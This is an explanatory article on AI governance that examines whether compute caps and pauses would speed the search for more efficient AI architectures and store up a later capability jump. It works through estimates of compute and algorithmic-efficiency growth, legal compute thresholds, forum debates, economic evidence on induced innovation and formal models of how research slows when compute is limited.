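# Compute caps and pauses in AI policy: whether they would speed up the search for better architectures and store up a later jump

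## Compute caps, pauses and overhang: what the terms mean

Compute caps and pauses are proposals to slow the development of artificial intelligence by limiting the computation that goes into it. Compute is the arithmetic that chips carry out to build or run an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the capacity of a chip or data centre is measured in FLOP per second. A government could forbid developers to train a model with more than a set number of FLOP, limit the chips themselves, or halt the training of stronger models for a time. Laboratories could adopt some of these limits voluntarily.

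Critics raise two objections. The first is that a cap makes compute scarce, which raises the reward for finding architectures (the basic designs of models) that need less of it. Researchers might then find better designs sooner, which would weaken the cap while it lasts and lead to a jump in capability when it ends. The second is that if a pause stops training but chip factories keep running, the stock of compute that nobody may use for training grows every month. Once the pause ended, developers could use that stock for one much larger training run, and capability would rise suddenly instead of gradually.

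How much force either objection has depends on what exactly a restriction stops, and on how fast everything else grows in the meantime.

### Training compute, efficiency and effective compute

A model's capability depends heavily on how much compute is used to train it, which means adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it handles its data well. It also depends on the quality of the methods. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from the research group Epoch AI, gives the usual definition of an improvement in methods, which is that a developer needs less training compute to reach the same capability. The switch from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, counts as an improvement, and so does better filtering of the training data. Such improvements are commonly called gains in algorithmic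 efficiency, although a good part of them comes from data.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and a year later better methods reach the same capability with a third as much, so efficiency has tripled. A model trained on 10^25 FLOP with the new methods would have needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old ones, so that is its effective compute. If the developer also uses five times as many FLOP, effective compute rises to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifteen times the starting point.

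A law that holds training runs at 10^25 FLOP would stop the fivefold yearly growth in training compute but not the threefold yearly gain from better methods. After two years, a capped developer would have nine times the effective compute it started with, and an uncapped one 225 times. This calculation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and the result depends a good deal on that assumption.

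### What each restriction stops

| Restriction | What stops | Chips | Experiments and efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-run cap | Training any one model with more than a set number of FLOP | The stock keeps growing | Experiments below the cap continue in any number; efficiency keeps rising |
| Research-compute cap | Spending more than a set amount of compute on all work that makes models more capable | The stock keeps growing, and developers may use it to run finished models | Experiments continue within the budget; efficiency still rises, more slowly if experiments are what limits it |
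| Cap on data-centre size | Operating any site above a set capacity | The total stock keeps growing, spread over more sites | Experiments continue; efficiency keeps rising, and so does the reward for methods that train one model across several sites |
| Cap on chip production | Making more than a set number of AI chips a year worldwide | The stock grows only as fast as the limit allows | Experiments continue, in competition with every other use of the chips; efficiency keeps rising |
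| Pause | Training stronger models, for a limited time | The stock keeps growing unless the pause extends to the factories | Experiments continue if the pause covers only large runs; efficiency rises as long as research goes on |

Limits on data centres and on chip production are both hardware caps, as is a limit on how many chips one actor may own.

The top two rows differ more than they appear to. Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research and development compute. A cap on single runs would not limit the rest of that spending.

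Actual proposals tend to combine several of these measures. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a regime in which states prohibit training above a threshold, gather all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory onwards, and restrict research that would make models generally more capable. Companies could keep running their existing models. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold progress back for more than a few months, and that they would have to lower the threshold once a dangerous model could be trained below it. He thus accepts that efficiency keeps rising under a cap, without conceding that the cap makes it rise faster, which is the disputed step in the efficiency objection.

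### The senses of "overhang"

The term "overhang", used for the feared jump, has caused a lot of confusion. In *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) reported that he had asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He found this definition useless because good enough methods would need very little hardware, so the claim means nothing until someone specifies how good the methods are. He advised avoiding the term or defining it at every use.

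The phrase goes back at least to 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Hard Takeoff* that computing hardware had run far ahead of the theory of AI. AI might therefore advance suddenly once someone got the theory right, and a successful program might spread onto thousands of times as much hardware within minutes. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) developed a related argument about timing in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, which Sandberg summarised in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford, leaving little hardware to run copies on. If insight is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving beyond what is needed while researchers search, so when they succeed they can run many copies at once, or faster ones. Sandberg also suggested deliberately slowing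 Moore's law, the long-running growth in what a chip can do, as a possible precaution, though he questioned who would want that.

According to a passage quoted in *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), the overhang grows every year that the algorithm remains unsolved, which is closer to the present objection. The forecasting project AI Impacts later defined the older sense in its reference entry *Hardware overhang* (2018) as a situation in which large quantities of hardware can switch to running powerful AI as soon as the software exists.

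All of that concerns cheap copies of a model that already exists, whereas the debate about pauses is mostly about training the next one. Stein-Perlman's proposed standard definition fits that debate better, because it defines overhang as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Hardware overhang in this sense is existing compute that a restriction keeps out of training and that developers could quickly use once the restriction ended. Stein-Perlman added in the comments that the relevant quantity is the hardware a laboratory could use if it wanted to, which may be far less than the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that a large amount of AI compute is outside the leading laboratories. A chip that serves another company's customers adds to a laboratory's overhang only if the laboratory can buy or rent it.

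Efficiency overhang is a store of better methods, found under a cap, that would produce a jump in capability if developers applied them to much more compute. The LessWrong glossary entry *Computing Overhang* describes a similar situation, in which new algorithms use existing computing power far better than the old ones did.

How large a jump a restriction stores up depends on its form. Under a cap on the size of training runs, developers keep training at the permitted size, so they use new methods as they appear and capability rises gradually. When the cap ends, the sudden jump comes from the extra compute and from any gains the new methods give only at larger scale. A pause on all training of stronger models stores up the whole improvement in methods as well as the unused chips, and the gains from the two multiply when it ends.

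### How fast training compute grows

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated on 5 November 2026, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times), doubling every 5.2 months. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers achieved this growth by using more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips.

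The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Training runs cannot outgrow the chip supply forever. The leading laboratories have so far taken a rising share of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI expects that within a few years they may hold so much of it that their growth will depend more directly on total production. The figure of 5 times a year for training compute therefore describes the past well but may be too high for the future, so using it to estimate how much progress a cap would prevent may overstate the effect.

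### How fast algorithmic efficiency grows

The estimates here run from about 3 times a year to about 60, and they do not all measure the same thing.

The lowest figure, which is also the best known, comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They estimated that the compute needed to pre-train a model to a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year from 2012 to 2023. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with a guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3 by Gundlach and colleagues, who looked at open models and removed the effect of falling hardware prices.

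The middle estimate, about 6 times a year, comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single capability scale, and then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k log F + b

where k is the gain in capability from more compute and b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k they needed models that differ in size but share a training recipe, and they had three such families, all from Meta's Llama series. The average was k = 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The weak point is k. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress at all) to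 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest figures. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks, then measured how fast the smallest amount of training compute needed to reach each level of capability fell. The median rate across levels was 16-fold per year, and an average weighted by Scher's own judgement was about 60-fold. These figures include post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason step by step.

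| Estimate | Models covered | What it measures | Time for the compute behind a fixed capability to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 3× a year (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | Pre-training only | 25 months |
| about 6× a year (Ho and colleagues) | 179 models, to 2025 | Methods at the frontier of capability | 15 months |
| 16× to 60× a year (Scher) | 2023–2025 | Catching up with a capability that already exists, post-training included | 10 to 7 months |

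The last column is plain arithmetic from the rates.

Part of the spread comes from having little data. Some of Scher's slopes rest on only two or three models, and they range from about 2 times a year at one level of capability to about 30,000 at another. A commenter argued that such results discredit the method, and suspected that two models that used compute wastefully, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were causing them. Scher reran the analysis without those models and got 16 and 44. The commenter then withdrew the suspicion about the two models, and also agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catching up. Overall, Scher expects about 20 times for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

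The more important difference is between catching up with an existing model and advancing beyond the best one. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is reachable and can train on the existing model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Scher's figures are the relevant ones for estimating how soon a small laboratory could reproduce a model that today takes an enormous training run. They are probably too high for estimating how fast capability would rise beyond today's best under a worldwide cap, because developers at the frontier would have no stronger model to learn from and wouldn't know whether their goal was reachable. The lower two estimates suit that question better, though the figure of 3 is probably too low because it leaves out post-training.

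The efficiency gain from a better algorithm can depend on the scale of training. In an experiment reported in Epoch AI's essay, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If many improvements behave this way, some of the apparent progress from new ideas really comes from a few old ones that yield larger gains as training runs grow. In that case, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes, the measured gains would have been much smaller if compute had stood still. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this and assumed that efficiency gains are the same at every scale. That assumption could fail badly under a cap, and efficiency might then grow more slowly than any of the historical rates suggests. The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all training, with an 80%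 interval from 2 to 50, and acknowledges that the number might change from one day to the next.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have already written compute thresholds into law. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) traces the main examples. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, contained the first threshold, at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act, adopted on 13 June 2024, has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models above 10^26 operations if the compute cost more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it.

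The American order and the European Act both used the threshold to trigger duties such as reporting, testing a model's capabilities and monitoring incidents, but neither banned training models above it. Pistillo and colleagues think thresholds should be used this way, as a filter for closer scrutiny. They also want a procedure for updating them, because compute is an imprecise guide to risk and new algorithms can sharply reduce how much of it an advanced model needs. At the rates above, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 FLOP in seven months to two years.

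Barnett's paper describes an outright ban on training above a fixed size as something governments might agree on in future. These two works do not establish whether any country had imposed such a ban by December 2026. The thresholds they describe are poor evidence on the efficiency objection, because a reporting duty gives a developer some reason to stay below the threshold but much less reason to redesign its models than a ban would.

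## The argument that a cap would speed up the search for better architectures

The boldest version of the efficiency objection is that a cap on training compute could make powerful AI arrive sooner. People have made this argument mostly in comments on LessWrong. One user, RussellThor, reports that someone there argued a cap would shift attention to finding better architectures, whereas people now put their resources into scaling inferior ones. He doesn't endorse the argument and is unsure of the merits of training caps, though he sees many downsides to very large data centres and little benefit.

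Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers scale up architectures that are far from the best possible, because scaling reliably pays.
2. A cap takes that option away.
3. Talent and money move to architecture search, which speeds up as a result.
4. The architectures that researchers find under the cap also work at large scale.

An enforced cap on training runs takes away the option of larger runs, so the dispute is about the argument's other steps and how much faster the search would have to go. Researchers might become more inventive under a cap and still end up with weaker models than they would otherwise have had, because they would also lose the growth in training compute.

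### Why a better architecture might need no large run

RussellThor's view of brains makes the argument much stronger. Brains learn from far less data than language models and generalise better from it. He thinks that if researchers worked out how brains learn, they could copy the method and quickly reach at least a very high human level on existing hardware. They would need no large training run, so a cap on large runs would not stop them.

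Another LessWrong commenter puts the computation of a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the European Union's threshold and less than a thousandth of the largest known training run. Some people on the forum go further and guess that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system. Others object that a brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, far more than such a card holds.

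Brains show that a more data-efficient way of learning exists, but they are much weaker evidence about how soon anyone will find it or whether a cap would help. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades without agreeing on how it works, and a cap on training runs would not obviously help them. RussellThor also argues that even the most gifted people make little progress in AI without data, compute and biology to copy, and he thinks this is why Turing and von Neumann did not come up with the Transformer. If he is right, moving clever people from scaling to architecture search may achieve less than the argument assumes.

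He concludes that it would be better to limit hardware. He worries that companies will build enormous data centres, fail to earn back the cost and sell them cheaply to owners with no interest in advanced AI. Once someone found a better architecture, those sites would suddenly become very powerful, with nobody prepared for it.

### Whether laboratories neglect efficiency today

The claim that laboratories pass over better designs has some support outside the forum. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, write that the industry has given efficiency low priority because using more resources is a simpler way to improve performance. But they also report that Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, and that lower electricity and water bills help its profits. They consider such incentives indirect and insufficient. A cut that large is hard to reconcile with neglect,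 although it applies to running finished models and the argument is about training them.

The usual reply is that laboratories want efficiency with or without a cap. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) accepts that closer scrutiny of large training runs could push researchers towards algorithmic breakthroughs. It adds that the incentives to find them are already very strong, because a better algorithm gets more effective compute from the same chips.

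Suppose a laboratory plans a $1 billion training run, and one of its researchers finds a method that halves the compute required for a given capability. Without the method, the laboratory would have to spend another $1 billion to get the same effective compute. The discovery is therefore worth up to $1 billion to a laboratory that is free to scale, and such discoveries are worth more when its runs are larger.

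A cap changes this sum in two ways. It raises the reward for a better method, because the laboratory can no longer buy extra compute at any price and has no other way to a stronger model. But the laboratory also can no longer apply the method to a larger run. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* argues that better algorithms probably lead developers to spend more on compute, though it warns against the popular comparison with energy, where most studies find that efficiency gains do not raise total consumption. If they do lead to more spending, part of the reward for a better algorithm comes from using it on more compute, and a cap removes that part. Which of these effects on the reward is larger is an empirical question.

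Stein-Perlman doubted the whole idea. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, he raised the possibility that laboratories unable to increase training compute would focus on algorithms, and dismissed it in brackets with the words "Sounds very false". His footnote 12 goes through the explanations he could imagine:

- Staff might switch from scaling to algorithms. He found this fairly plausible, but had a vague sense that research labour does not transfer so easily.
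- Funding might switch. He thought that a shortage of funds was not what held laboratories back.
- Laboratories might have been making much less algorithmic progress than they freely could. In that case, he asked, why weren't they making more?

He added that some algorithmic improvements only become possible, or only become the best choice, at larger scales.

A commenter under the LessWrong copy of the post tried to answer his question. The commenter agreed that laboratories work on efficiency, but argued that researchers who expect twice as much compute for the next run look for different improvements from those who expect no more. A laboratory that can scale prefers modest gains that will probably work. Few people at the laboratories try for very large gains, because most such attempts will fail. On this view, an efficiency overhang already exists, and a cap would push researchers to exploit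 it.

The commenter offered several pieces of evidence. Human brains do not seem to differ much in architecture from chimpanzee brains, which suggests that intelligence may have a simple core that researchers have yet to find. Laboratories had not replaced the Transformer with RWKV, a design that looked much cheaper to run. They had also reduced the numerical precision of their calculations step by step, although small experiments could have shown early on that very low precision works. The commenter also had some private ideas for huge gains, most of which probably wouldn't work.

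None of this is strong evidence. The commenter conceded that RWKV saves compute when running a model but, as far as they knew, not when training one, and that it might fail in very large models. Others on the forum have since pointed out that several alternatives, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, match the Transformer without substantially beating it, so researchers evidently did look for something better. All these designs may share a limitation that a more radical design would avoid. That possibility is a reason to keep searching, but it does not show that laboratories have ignored an easy gain.

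The commenter also argues that very large efficiency gains take little compute to test, because the methods themselves need little compute. This point can support either side, since universities, start-ups and hobbyists can test such methods now. They have always worked with scarce compute and have had every reason to look for these gains. As Bornstein and Bedi describe it, leading companies adopt new research once someone publishes it and apply it at larger scale. A cap would therefore extend an existing scarcity of compute to the laboratories, which do employ a large share of the talent. By Bornstein and Bedi's figures, nearly 70% of those who completed AI doctorates in 2023 went into industry.

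Stein-Perlman answered that if searching for fundamentally more efficient techniques were the better way to find ones that scale, he would expect laboratories to be trying it already. He asked for evidence, and said that contrary opinions from people at major laboratories would change his mind. The commenter only weakly expected compute limits to make things worse, and accepted that limits would probably gain a moderate amount of time, since researchers cannot switch to working on efficiency immediately.

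### Where the people and the money would go

Even if a cap freed people and money from scaling, they could go to products instead of architecture search, as Stein-Perlman mentioned. A laboratory barred from training larger models could have its staff work on selling its existing ones, then return to algorithms once it had used up the easy product ideas. Stein-Perlman thought it more likely, though, that products and powerful models don't compete much for effort.

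CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expected in *AI and Compute* that cost, chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating many processors would soon slow the growth of training compute, even without a cap. Researchers would then have to turn partly to other approaches, and CSET expected many to choose methods for specific applications. It gave the example of AlphaFold, which made great progress on a long-standing problem in biology without record amounts of compute. Such work would do little to bring general AI closer.

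The slowdown that CSET expected has not come. The training compute of the largest models grew 600,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, or about 5.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI puts growth since 2020 at fivefold a year. So nobody has yet observed how the field as a whole reacts when compute stops growing.

A cap might also drive investors away. Stein-Perlman pointed out that progress in AI attracts revenue, investors and talented staff, which lead to more progress. A cap that made the next model less impressive would reduce all three. A LessWrong discussion of data-centre bans describes two possible effects. Companies might explore other approaches while they still have vast capital to spend, or investors might take a ban as a sign that the world does not want AI research in any form and withdraw from all of it. The person who started the discussion was unsure which effect would be larger but, on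 balance, supported obstructing data centres.

Adding people also does not speed up research proportionally. In a comment under *Archimedes's Shortform* on LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that an AI company would be about equally glad to have its staff work 1.6 times as fast or to have twice as much compute. His guess is about faster staff rather than more staff, and he thinks employees work poorly in parallel, whereas compute can be split very well among many experiments. He also considered it plausible that well-enforced export controls would cut Chinese AI companies' compute to a third, and thought this would substantially slow their algorithmic progress.

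His remark points to the other main reply, that research also uses compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that researchers must run experiments to develop and check new algorithms, so restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress. This reply is weaker against a training-run cap, because laboratories could use the chips intended for the largest runs to do experiments instead, and the search might well speed up.

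### Whether methods found under a cap work at scale

A method found under a cap can add to a later jump only if it also works on much larger runs. A closely related question is whether key improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Henry Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats this as a main point of dispute about how fast algorithms alone could advance AI.

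The commenter under *Cruxes for overhang* granted that the easiest discoveries under a cap would be ones that don't scale, since a cap would remove the need for new methods to scale well before laboratories could use them. But the commenter feared that some other discoveries would scale, and that a few fundamentally better techniques would be enough.

Some experimental evidence suggests that useful discoveries need not depend on scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) distinguishes improvements that help only as compute increases from others, such as layer normalisation, that also help very small models. It suggests that researchers could find more improvements of the second kind under hardware controls. That would let progress continue under a cap, but the paper doesn't show that a cap would speed progress up.

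### What economists know about scarcity and invention

The argument is based on the idea that when an input becomes scarce or expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it or replace it. Economists call this induced innovation, and there is good evidence of it in other industries.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The American government had originally listed 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review, so the economists could compare affected firms with Chinese firms that had imported the dropped products but none of the restricted ones. Relative to this comparison group, the affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their spending on research and development rose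 by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. The changes appeared quickly and grew over time. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, patent applications related to those goods more than quadrupled.

The comparison is careful, but it transfers poorly to a compute cap. The restricted goods already existed abroad, so Chinese firms knew they could be made, and much of the inventing went into making them at home. Firms could not avoid a worldwide cap on training runs this way, because home-made chips would count towards it too. Patents and research budgets also measure effort, whereas the argument about caps concerns results. China's 2010 cuts in rare-earth exports may be a closer parallel. Liu and colleagues cite a study which found that the cuts led to alternative supplies and to innovation worldwide in the industries that use rare earths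 heavily.

A few writers have applied the idea to compute, though none has measured the effect. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* states, "Scarcity fosters innovation", and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes Chinese developers adapting to the export controls by building models that need less compute. Both rely on DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for efficient models, but one company's success cannot show how fast it would have advanced with more chips.

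Bornstein and Bedi come closest to applying this argument deliberately. They start from the Porter hypothesis, a claim in environmental economics that well-designed regulation makes firms more efficient and competitive. They propose a cap-and-trade system for AI computation, in which each company receives an allowance and may sell what it does not use. Their formal result concerns the computation companies use to run models, so it has little bearing on a cap on training. The incentive would also differ, because under a plain training-run cap, a developer that becomes more efficient has no spare allowance to sell and gains only a better model.

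Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies a production model from economics to AI research, with compute fixed and research labour growing. The model shows what additional researchers could achieve, but it does not cover whether a shortage of compute would bring them in. None of these works estimates how much a limit on training compute would speed up gains in algorithmic efficiency, which is the number the argument depends on.

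### How much faster efficiency would have to grow

It is possible to work out how large that number would have to be. What follows is plain arithmetic on assumed growth rates. Suppose that without a cap, algorithmic efficiency grows a-fold and training compute c-fold each year. Under a cap, training compute stands still and efficiency grows b-fold. If effective compute starts at 1 in both cases, then after t years it is

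(a × c)^t without a cap, and b^t under one.

While the cap is in force, capability keeps pace only if b is at least a × c. With a = 3 and c = 5, efficiency would have to grow 15-fold a year. Efficiency gains compound, so growth rates should be compared by their logarithms, and log 15 is about 2.5 times log 3. Researchers would therefore have to achieve in one year what now takes them about two and a half years.

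The required speed-up is 1 + log c / log a, where c is the yearly growth factor for training compute and a is the one for efficiency. It falls to 1.9 if efficiency already grows sixfold a year and to 1.7 if it grows tenfold. It would be 1.8 if efficiency grew threefold a year and growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the chip supply grows.

The condition is much easier to meet once the cap has ended. If training compute then returns to the level it would have reached without the cap, it no longer affects the comparison. After a cap of T years, the ratio of effective compute in the capped world to that in the uncapped world is (b/a)^T, so the capped world has more effective compute whenever b is larger than a. The table gives this ratio for a three-year cap, again with a = 3 and c = 5.

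| Yearly growth of efficiency under the cap (b) | Capped world relative to uncapped, just before the cap ends | After training compute has returned to trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1/422 | 0.3 |
| 3-fold (no change) | 1/125 | 1 |
| 4-fold | 1/53 | 2.4 |
| 15-fold | 1 | 125 |

With b = 4, the capped world is behind by a factor of 53 on the last day of the cap and ahead by a factor of 2.4 once compute is back on trend. The lead depends on compute returning fully to trend and on the new methods keeping their full advantage in large runs. If developers reached only half the trend level of compute, or if the new methods lost half their advantage in large runs, b would have to exceed 3.8 for the capped world to come out ahead. If developers reached only a fifth of the trend level, b would have to exceed 5.1.

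The claim that a cap would bring powerful AI forward while still in force therefore holds only if b reaches 15, at least if larger runs of today's architectures would also lead to powerful AI. A LessWrong commenter who prefers nationalising AI development to pausing it expects that more efficient algorithms would keep progress going almost as fast under a pause, which would require b to be nearly 15. RussellThor's premise about brains changes the requirement. If today's architectures will never reach human-level AI however far developers scale them, growth in training compute does not help to reach it. Only the speed of the search matters, so a cap brings the date forward whenever b exceeds a.

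The commenter under *Cruxes for overhang* also needs only b to be larger than a, because they worry about what happens when more compute becomes available again. Read literally, the commenter compares the two worlds at the same amount of compute, not on the same date. If compute merely resumed its old growth when the cap ended, the capped world would reach any given amount later, after more years of research. It could then be ahead at that amount even if the cap had slowed the research, but for policy it matters more which world is ahead on a given date.

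Stein-Perlman doubts that b would exceed a, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives a reason to expect that any difference would be small. CSET thought that better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to make up fully for slower growth in compute, which means that b would probably stay below a × c but could still be larger than a. The Brookings claim that scarcity fosters innovation implies only that b exceeds a.

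The Chinese firms that Liu and colleagues studied allow a rough estimate. If a cap raised AI research effort by the same 49%, and if the logarithm of efficiency grew in proportion to effort, efficiency would grow about 5.1-fold a year instead of 3-fold. That is far short of 15-fold, but enough to put the capped world well ahead once compute had fully returned to trend. The estimate favors the argument because it assumes that 49% more effort brings 49% more progress, and that researchers have all the compute they want for experiments. A cap on training runs might leave them that compute, but a tight cap on research compute would not.

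## Models of how research slows when compute is limited

Whether a world with compute caps falls behind or catches up depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows when compute is scarce. Several formal models address this question, and most adapt a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, in which research effort produces new ideas but ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In AI, research effort consists mainly of people and the compute they use for experiments. The models differ mostly in how far one can replace the other.

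### A model in which experiment compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, leave people out of their main model. They measure progress by the time horizon, a statistic from the AI evaluation organisation METR. An AI model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

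The capability equation is

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon in minutes, A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute in FLOP. A × C is therefore effective compute, and F is whatever smooth function turns it into a time horizon. The research equation is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where dA/dt is the speed at which efficiency rises, E is experiment compute, λ (lambda) is how strongly extra experiments speed up research, and β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Every improvement raises the bottom of that fraction, so growth holds steady only if experiment compute keeps growing as well. In the long run efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute.

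If training and experiments keep constant shares of a laboratory's research and development (R&D) compute, the two equations combine into

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

where γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same. Since γ, λ and β are constants, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

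Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95 at OpenAI. The 1 in the brackets is the contribution of larger training runs and λ/β is that of research, so the two matter about equally. With these values, a cap on training runs that let experiment compute keep growing would cut the growth of the time horizon roughly in half.

A cap on all R&D compute would slow research more. Efficiency would keep rising, but more and more slowly. If β = 1 and efficiency is initially tripling each year, the research equation implies that freezing experiment compute would leave efficiency 4.3 times as high after three years, compared with 27 times if experiment compute had kept growing. Efficiency would multiply by an average of 1.6 a year under the freeze, so the capped world would still be behind after compute returned to trend.

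To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models were trained with nearly the same methods. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after correcting for models whose training used compute inefficiently. However, the lines flattened somewhat at the top.

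This supports the capability equation but does not test the research equation, which matters more for the efficiency objection. The historical trend cannot test the research equation well either, because compute, staff and time horizons all grew rapidly over the same years.

The forecasts use OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, under which growth slows after about 2028. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay for tasks of that length is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening in the two families is real, the delays are longer still, with week-long tasks at 50% reliability delayed by seven years instead of two.

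An appendix adds researchers to the model. If the growth of compute is halved while staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, the growth of the time horizon then falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The appendix gives labour a weight of two-thirds in research, although the estimate it cites gives that weight to compute. The slip makes little difference, since with compute growing 3.7-fold a year, the cut is about 42% with the appendix's weighting and 47% with the cited one.

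Compute growth may slow even if no law limits it. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the result, because the laboratory must first build data centres, then power plants, and eventually chip factories. It expected laboratories to run fewer or smaller experiments as a result.

### Ten times less compute

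An analysis posted on LessWrong in July 2026 covers a more drastic case, in which a company loses 90% of its R&D compute while AI systems are taking over its research. The company cuts experiments, automated researchers and final training runs in the same proportion. It would then take about six times as long to reach the next milestone (80% interval 3.5 to 8) as a company that reached the same capability and then only stopped adding compute and staff.

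The calculation uses a modified version of AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), one of a line of models that forecast how fast AI research will speed up as AI does more of it. Such models usually multiply today's efficiency by all the compute a developer has ever used for training, which gives the wrong result when compute is suddenly cut. If the modeller divides past training compute by ten, the developer in effect loses an AI model it has already built, and the estimated slowdown is too large. If the modeller leaves past training compute unchanged, each new method in effect improves training runs that finished years earlier, and the estimated slowdown is too small.

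The July analysis therefore applies each new method only to compute spent after its discovery. Effective compute accumulates at the rate T × S, where T is the FLOP a company can spend on training in a year and S is algorithmic efficiency. Just after the cut, T and the rate of progress are both a tenth of what they were. As efficiency rises, each year's training adds more relative to what has already accumulated, and the rate of progress partly recovers. It settles at the growth rate of efficiency, which is also lower because the company runs fewer experiments.

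The slowdown factor N then works out as

N = 10^((ε + β)/(1 + β))

where 10^ε is the factor by which research effort falls when compute falls tenfold, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If ideas did not get harder, N would be 10^ε. If they got harder extremely quickly, N would be the full 10, because a company with less hardware needs better methods to reach the same capability and those would be almost out of reach. With ε = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, N is 5.6.

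The simplifications pull in different directions:

- The analysis treats training as one continuous run. A real company sometimes has to start a new model from scratch, which is much slower with a tenth of the compute, so the true slowdown may be larger.
- The company cannot shift compute from one use to another. A real one could protect whatever mattered most to it, so the true slowdown may be smaller.
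- The formula assumes that ε stays the same over the whole tenfold range. This is least certain for a cut made today, while people still do much of the research. A simulated cut two years before AI could fully automate coding gave a factor of about 5.
- The comparison company has frozen compute. Against a company whose compute kept growing, the slowdown would be greater.

The estimate of ε comes from a poll of AI researchers, and most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about how fast efficiency is growing now.

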